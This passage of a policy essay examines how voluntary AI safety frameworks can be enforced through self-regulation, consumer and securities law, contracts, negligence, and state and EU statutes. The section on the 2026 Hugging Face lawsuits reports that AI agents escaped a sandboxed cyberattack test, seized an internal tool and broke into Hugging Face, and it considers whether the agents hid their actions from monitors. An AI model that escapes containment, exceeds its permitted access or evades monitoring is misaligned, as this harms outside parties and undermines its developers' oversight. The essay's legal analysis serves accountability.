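The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded itself once a year, and nobody else had to check the grade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

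King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme worked. Since 1987, US law had required factories to report their releases of a long list of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

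Raw totals would have made large factories look bad and treated methanol like a nerve agent, so the researchers made two adjustments.

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and added up each facility's weighted emissions.
2. They estimated what a facility of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit that year, and subtracted this from the actual figure. A positive result meant a dirtier plant than expected.

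They then averaged the results for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for company size and other differences.

Members improved more slowly, with a membership coefficient of −0.045 (standard error 0.014). The effect is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement, but very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made its members improve faster than other companies.

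The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the reputation that membership offered.

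Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more honestly at the start or had already made the easiest cuts. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. The study did not measure accidents, which the codes also covered and which are closer to what people fear from AI.

Later work mostly tried to explain the result. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, all its companies suffer the consequences, so each is tempted to let the others make the effort. AI developers have the same problem, since a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

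By 2002 Lenox had presented a follow-up study at a conference. He attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. So a voluntary programme can improve when somebody shows that it is not working, but the researchers could show this only because a law had forced the factories to report their emissions.

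Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry, at least according to Joseph Rees, whose account King and Lenox cite. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. The institute twice passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The industry was also small, and regulation had reduced competition within it.

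Frontier AI is an even smaller industry, which should make it easier for companies to watch one another. But they compete fiercely, and no comparable US government agency licenses their models.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

A promise with no penalty might still work by changing how people inside a company think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this on software developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

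The researchers recruited 63 students and 105 professionals and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 short scenarios, most of them drawn from real dilemmas developers had described online.

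The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could take source code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who saw the code of ethics, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it.

That scenario also shows a weakness of the experiment, because a code can hardly improve on answers that are already nearly unanimous. The samples were fairly small, and participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a manager. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code's text adds to a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code in front of them, and others found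 no effect.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognizing the story was willing to write such software. The other students were more willing. This was a side result and may reflect differences between the students, but it suggests that a story about consequences can influence decisions more than a list of principles.

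The actual Volkswagen case also shows the risk of relying on penalties alone. Engineers had raised objections with management but not with the authorities, and by 2017 the affair had cost the company $30 billion. Volkswagen faced a very large penalty (F) and cheated anyway, presumably because the people responsible thought the probability of being caught (p) was close to zero.

A written code may still be useful inside an AI company. A safety framework can assign tasks, set up reviews and give employees a text to cite when they disagree with a manager. The ACM experiment tested none of these uses, but it does suggest that publishing principles and hoping staff absorb them will achieve little.

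### The case for voluntary rules

The usual arguments for self-regulation are speed, expertise and room to experiment, and all three have some force in AI. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, only months after GPT-4 came out, and no legislature could have passed a good law on frontier models in that time. The companies also know more about their models than any regulator does. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal and consider more than their legal risk. A law written in 2023 might have required tests that were obsolete by 2025.

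Voluntary rules can also spread good practice. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, had the six highest scores on the White House commitments. They averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The members are among the richest developers, so the Forum may have contributed little to their scores. But it has not become a refuge for the worst performers, as Responsible Care partly did.

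The argument from experiment holds, however, only if somebody can measure the results. King and Lenox could measure pollution, but Wang and colleagues could mostly measure paperwork, because no law made the companies reveal how they protected their weights or what their tests had found. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. This would take little effort and would raise p. If companies will not do it voluntarily, a law that required only disclosure would still leave them free to experiment.

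The argument that voluntary rules can be adopted quickly is also weaker than it was in 2023. It justifies using them while a legislature decides what to do, but it becomes less convincing each year the temporary arrangement lasts. The companies accepted the White House commitments only as a stopgap.

Selective compliance is a serious objection to voluntary commitments because it affects the most important promises first. A company that keeps nine easy promises and breaks one hard one looks reliable on any scorecard that counts them equally. In AI, the hard promises are to delay a model, secure its weights against a capable government, or stop training. Companies have kept some of these, as OpenAI did in 2026, but the delays were short or the products were faulty. No developer is known to have held back a popular and profitable model for a long time while its rivals went ahead.

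Many people inside the companies seem to share this concern about competition. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to pace the development of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Employees would have less reason to ask for this if their company could slow down whenever it thought it should. A rule that applied to every company would lower C for each of them, because a company that paused would no longer lose customers to one that did not. The companies would struggle to set up such a rule themselves, since antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

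According to King's later work in the Tuck School of Business article, effective self-regulation programmes have impartial checks on compliance and rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. AI developers have begun to accept impartial checks, with METR's reviews and the audits promised at the White House. The threat of regulation is weaker, given President Trump's promise not to limit AI development.

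## How existing law can hold a company to its own words

The legal penalty F in the cost condition is zero for a voluntary commitment, but existing law can sometimes raise it. A company that claims to have a safeguard it lacks may have deceived its customers or investors, or broken a contract. It may also have given an injured stranger good evidence of carelessness. Judges and legislators developed these rules for other industries, such as shoes, insurance and tugboats, and each rule covers only part of what a safety framework promises.

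### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement it issued in 1983, it has to show three things:

1. The company said, omitted or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who took the misleading meaning were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

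The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. If reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. That rule would matter for many frameworks, because it makes ambiguity a poor defense. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company also called its own wording "ambiguous".

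The FTC has often used this test against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2011 it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and had then repeatedly made it public. Facebook paid nothing at first, but it accepted a twenty-year order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. So a company may pay little for a first broken promise, but the resulting order can turn a voluntary commitment into an enforceable duty.

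A company that rewrites a promise can still be held to the original. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then changed its policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. AI developers could easily avoid this precedent, because a revised framework normally covers future models and few people have given the developer anything in return for the old terms.

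Consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but states have their own laws against deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have lately been the most active enforcers. Eight of them announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the FTC has also confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

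A deception claim based on a safety framework is usually weakest on materiality. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but a company could reply that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of its developer's tests on biological weapons. That reply would be less convincing from a company that advertises its safety record to banks and hospitals. Deception law also does not prohibit weak safeguards that a company describes honestly.

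A company may be held to the claims in its framework even though a framework is not an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered press releases and letters in which Nike had answered critics of its suppliers' factories in Asia. Nike had claimed, for example, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued, alleging that such claims were false. Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and so had strong First Amendment protection. The court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, which gets less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers in order to sell its products.

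A framework fits that description fairly well when a developer publishes it where customers will read it and describes its own tests in it. The developer's views on what Congress should do would still have full protection.

Nike settled in 2003 and agreed to give $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether its claims were false. Kasky had been able to sue even though he had lost nothing himself. California's voters changed that rule in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property to sue, though the state's attorney general can still sue without such a loss.

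### Misleading investors

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, has to prove more than the FTC does. The company must have misstated a material fact, or made its statements misleading by leaving one out, and must have done so knowingly or recklessly. The investor must also have relied on the statement when trading (courts often presume this for widely traded shares) and have lost money because of it. The usual remedy is damages for the fall in the share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can also sue.

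Many suits over codes of conduct fail early because judges treat the codes as puffery, language too vague or promotional for anyone to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's code, then resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken it, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union's retirement fund sued. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, called such a code "inherently aspirational". It reasoned that a code sets out how people should behave, so a breach does not make it false. The judges also worried that any other rule would turn ordinary misconduct into securities fraud. Under the same reasoning, claims based on most of the Library Bill of Rights would fail, because it repeatedly uses the word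 "should".

*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) was a harder case because the company was describing something it said it had already done. Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules, which gave them little information about whether those policies were any good. In 2016 the federal Medicare agency found serious violations and stopped the company from enrolling new customers in some plans. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, still called the statements a textbook example of puffery.

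A developer that writes of "robust" safeguards is in much the same position as Cigna. A safety statement is more likely to support a suit if it describes something that already exists, can be checked against records, and was meant to ease a concern investors actually had. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published its injury rates to show that its mines were safe. In 2010 an explosion at one of them killed 29 people. A federal judge let the investors' suit proceed in 2012, and they later settled for $265 million.

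Companies often mix claims of fact with statements of aims. Anthropic (2026) introduces a web page as an account of "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". "Meeting" is a claim of fact, whereas "working towards" is closer to an aim, so a lawyer would want to know which verb applied to each commitment.

### Anthropic's offering documents

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The filing was public by late October, and Anthropic amended it in November.

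A false statement in an S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the public, is easier to sue over than the same words on a website. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, someone who bought shares issued under the registration statement has to show that it contained a material misstatement or misleading omission when it took effect. The buyer need not prove that the company knew of the error and usually need not have read the document. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defense. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, or below the offering price if the buyer paid more. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the legal protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings.

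A company that repeats its safety statements in an S-1 takes on legal risk mainly through the specific claims, because a general statement that it is committed to safety is still puffery there.

Statements of opinion fall in between. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company that writes "we believe" can be liable if it omits facts that undercut the basis a reasonable investor would expect for that belief. If Anthropic's final S-1 had repeated the August risk report's public conclusion about AI-accelerated research but left out the doubts in the private version, share buyers could have argued that the omission misled them. The November amendment reversed that conclusion, which removed much of the legal risk.

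Much of the safety language in Anthropic's IPO filing consists of warnings. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning helps the company answer a complaint that it hid the danger, but it helps much less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook on that theory over the misuse of users' data.

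A commentator at The State of AI thought Anthropic would be in trouble however it worded the risk. Using its own staff's terms would give plaintiffs' lawyers a damaging admission, but if it played the risk down, public statements by one of its senior alignment researchers would contradict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company had played down both the risk and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, investors have been told to expect less from the company on safety than readers of its public statements might.

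The biggest limit on this route is that even a successful suit compensates shareholders for a lower share price and gives nothing to people harmed by a model.

### Putting a framework into a contract

In a contract claim, the plaintiff has to prove a binding agreement, a breach of one of its terms and, to recover damages, a loss caused by the breach. Members of the public usually can't prove an agreement, because the company never made one with them. Even customers can fail to prove one. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, passengers sued over the privacy policy on the airline's website. A federal judge ruled in 2004 that the privacy policy was not a contract because it was a broad statement of company policy.

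The parties can make a framework enforceable by writing it into a contract. A government department that buys AI services could require the developer to follow its framework, and could cancel the contract or claim damages if it did not. A contractor that knowingly bills the US government while hiding a serious breach may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which provides for triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. A bank or hospital could negotiate a similar clause, but an individual user normally has to accept the developer's standard terms.

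The contract clause should name a specific version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and a contract that adopted the policy with all future amendments would let the developer change its own obligations.

A company's promises to its employees may also be enforceable as contracts. In 1985 New Jersey's supreme court held that a promise in a staff manual to dismiss people only for good cause could bind the employer, unless the manual carried a prominent disclaimer. An AI company's employees might rely on similar reasoning if their handbook promised no retaliation for reporting a breach of the framework.

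None of this necessarily helps people who have no contract with the company. Wal-Mart's contracts with foreign suppliers included a code of labour standards and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. Workers at those factories sued Wal-Mart when conditions fell short of the code. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2009 that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised the workers that it would. Claims by people at risk from an AI model would fail for the same reason unless the developer's contract gave them rights of their own, and few developers would sign such a contract.

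### Using a framework as evidence of carelessness

Someone who has had no dealings with a company can still sue it for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the plaintiff's injury or loss. The plaintiff can use the company's framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. The remedy is damages.

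The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the forecasts of a gale, and two barges sank. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

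Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. If most leading developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, a company that doesn't will struggle to justify skipping the tests, even if it never signed a pledge. This influence on companies that didn't sign may be the joint pledges' most useful legal effect. If the whole industry tests too little, a jury can still find its custom inadequate.

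Courts disagree more about whether a company's own rules can be used against it. Many let the jury hear that the company broke its rules, but treat them as evidence and not as the legal standard. In 1915 Virginia's supreme court excluded such rules from evidence, reasoning that nobody can fix a legal duty to others by adopting private rules. Excluding them protects a careful company from being held to a stricter standard than a careless one, but it also keeps the jury from learning what the company itself thought was necessary.

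A promise can occasionally create a new legal duty. A company that undertakes to protect people and does so carelessly may be liable to them if they relied on its protection or if its carelessness put them in greater danger. But few strangers could show that they relied on an AI company's safety framework by dropping their own precautions.

A plaintiff's case is weakest on duty and causation. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A plaintiff must also prove that the promised safeguard would have prevented the harm. Damages come after an injury, which is too late for the worst accidents the frameworks are meant to prevent.

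### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI left off the filters that restrain its public models and relied on a closed test environment to keep the AI agents off the internet. Bot Mutiny summarizes what happened next, based on a legal complaint that draws largely on reports by OpenAI and METR.

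- By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software tool.
- On June 26 they took administrator control of the tool.
- OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later.
- On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part.

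OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and it brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorized access but no damages.

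As a private plaintiff, LASST must show that it suffered a loss itself. It points to the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other work to brief officials and the public about the attack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's argument more plausible.

Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer-crime law requires, may be harder. A California law in force since January stops a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". That removes a defense, but LASST still has to show what the company knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

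LASST's claim would work equally well against a company that had published nothing about safety. California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, depends partly on what OpenAI had said. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta argues that these assurances violated the Unfair Competition Law and that the testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

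*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be true, and it could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's standard, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows why that defense would not be complete. The deception claim will depend largely on OpenAI's exact words. A judge might dismiss "robust monitoring" as puffery, but "constant" oversight is a factual claim that can be tested.

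Neither suit is a negligence case. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff in a negligence case, but LASST's founder told *WIRED* in September that the company was not taking action. Florida alleges negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation in a broader suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In September Florida also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes another case, filed in San Francisco on November 12, that seeks to halt advanced AI development altogether. The California cases are all at an early stage.

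### One safeguard in two sentences

Suppose a developer publishes one of these two sentences about the same safeguard.

- **Vague:** "We maintain robust human oversight of our test environments."
- **Dated and measurable:** "Since March 1, 2026, our staff have reviewed every alert from our test environments within one hour."

Now suppose the company's records show that a fifth of the alerts in June waited more than a day, and that agents escaped during one of those delays and damaged a stranger's network.

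| Route | Vague sentence | Dated sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer deception | Probably puffery, unless there was hardly any oversight | False; the FTC or a state must still show that it mattered to customers |
| Securities fraud | Probably puffery, as in the Cigna case | False; investors must also prove knowledge or recklessness, and a loss |
| Offering document | Still puffery | False; buyers need not prove knowledge |
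| Contract that includes the sentence | The parties argue about "robust" | A clear breach; the customer can cancel if the contract allows it, or prove a loss |
| Negligence | Of little use to the stranger | Evidence that the company thought an hour was a sensible limit |

The tense of the second sentence matters. If the developer had written that its staff "will review" every alert within an hour, a later failure would not make the sentence false when published. In a fraud case, investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for it. Contract law can enforce promises about the future, but most people affected have no contract. So a developer that wants outsiders to be able to hold it to a promise should also report regularly on whether it kept it. Each report is a new statement of fact, and a false report can support a suit.

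Precision also has limits, because the second sentence would still be true if staff looked at every alert within an hour and did nothing about any of them.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

One objection to holding companies to their words is that they will respond by promising less. Because a specific sentence can cost a company millions and a vague one costs nothing, any competent lawyer will recommend vague wording. The company with the most detailed framework would take the greatest legal risk, and a rival that published nothing would take none.

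There is some evidence for this. After the *Kasky* ruling, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. American employers reacted to the decisions on staff manuals by filling the manuals with disclaimers. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 is further evidence, though a company about to sell shares has other reasons to sound ordinary.

But Nike began reporting again in 2005, and named more than 700 of the factories that made its products. Campaigners and customers still wanted the information, and their demand soon outweighed the legal risk. A company can also lower its risk by being accurate, which is better for business than silence if buyers want evidence. And the public loses little when a lawyer deletes a sentence like the vague one above, because nobody could have held the company to it.

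Liability may improve frameworks by making companies separate what they do now from what they hope to do. In 1996, Shirley Wiegand wanted librarians to make a similar distinction. A developer can still publish ambitious aims, as long as it does not present them as existing safeguards.

The objection is strongest for costly promises about the future, such as a promise to pause development. A company gains little from making such a promise and may well drop it if its lawyers see a risk of a lawsuit. The objection is much weaker for statements about current tests and controls, because the company can check the facts before it publishes. Neither reply addresses the company that stays silent, since existing law punishes misleading statements but seldom requires a developer to describe its safeguards. Some states have begun to address this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and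 banning misleading statements about it.

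## Laws that make developers follow their published frameworks

California was the first state to require the largest AI developers to disclose their safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies covered by the act must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The legislature chose the topics each framework must cover and left nearly all of the content to the company.

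A law that makes developers follow their published frameworks turns a voluntary commitment into an enforceable duty, and legislators don't have to know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities to write one. The Illinois rule on library grants was a weaker version of this kind of law, with no procedure for checking compliance.

California's legislators based the law on what companies were already doing, much as Maryland's based theirs on the library code. The act's findings say that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. California Assembly analysts described the bill as a "very light-touch approach". A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

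### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

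A company can estimate its computation before training begins, so it can usually tell in advance whether the act applies. But computation doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so a developer that learns to build an equally dangerous model with less computation falls outside the act. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

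The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The act covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

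The act sets no threshold of its own and does not specify which safeguards are good enough. A company could apparently cover the topic of outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them.

The act's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. Without the words "comply with", the act would only be a disclosure law, and a company that ignored its published framework might be liable only for misleading people.

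A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

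The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Unlike in an ordinary deception case, the state does not have to show that the statement mattered to customers. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that defense does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework. So a company that honestly misreads its own framework may escape liability for saying it complied but still be liable for failing to comply.

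The act specifically protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that it has violated the act, including by breaking its own framework. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

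The act's whistleblower protections are probably its most valuable part for detecting breaches, because outsiders can see whether a document is missing but usually only employees know whether a safeguard was running. The act defines who is protected narrowly, which leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower law still covers them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report incidents, but the state does not have to review their reports.

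### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
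2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. But nobody was hurt, and nobody has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, partly because the act excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

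That last point is debatable. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack, not to make them deceive the company. If the agents hid their actions from OpenAI's monitors, the fourth category might still apply. The state would then have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard after an attack that killed nobody.

Another large gap in the incident rule is that the reports developers file are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning in 2027, the public will get only an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

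On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it, and that the request came in the last days of the legislative session. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

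Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, and described it as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. A law that covered near misses would have been more useful in July, but the governor also had to sign it, and the developers had already helped to defeat one bill.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

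The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions and ten topics almost word for word, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

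The larger difference is that New York creates an office to run the law within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Developers fund the office, which can write rules and consider requiring more reports from them. They must send summaries of internal risks to the state every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets each company choose its own reasonable schedule.

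A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office cannot refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The specific penalty for failing to file is small for a large developer, at $1,000 a day or $365,000 a year.

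According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of New York's law dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audits in earlier drafts. In California, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required third-party audits every year from 2030, a delay that Assembly staff said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Under the enacted law, a developer only has to describe how it uses third parties.

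Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it requires audits. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three main conditions: the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, the auditor must have no financial conflict of interest, and the report must cover both the company's compliance with the act and its internal controls.

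An Illinois auditor will have a firmer standard than one working under the White House's Joint Commitment, who checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The Illinois law lists the topics a framework must cover, so an auditor can object if one is missing. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the task as an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. The auditor may therefore have little to criticize if a company faithfully follows a weak framework. The company also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without any other financial tie.

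None of the three states lets an injured member of the public sue under its law. New York and Illinois expressly rule this out, while California lets only its Attorney General seek penalties.

### The duties in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union put binding safety duties in law and used a voluntary document to explain how to meet them. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

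Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue, if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

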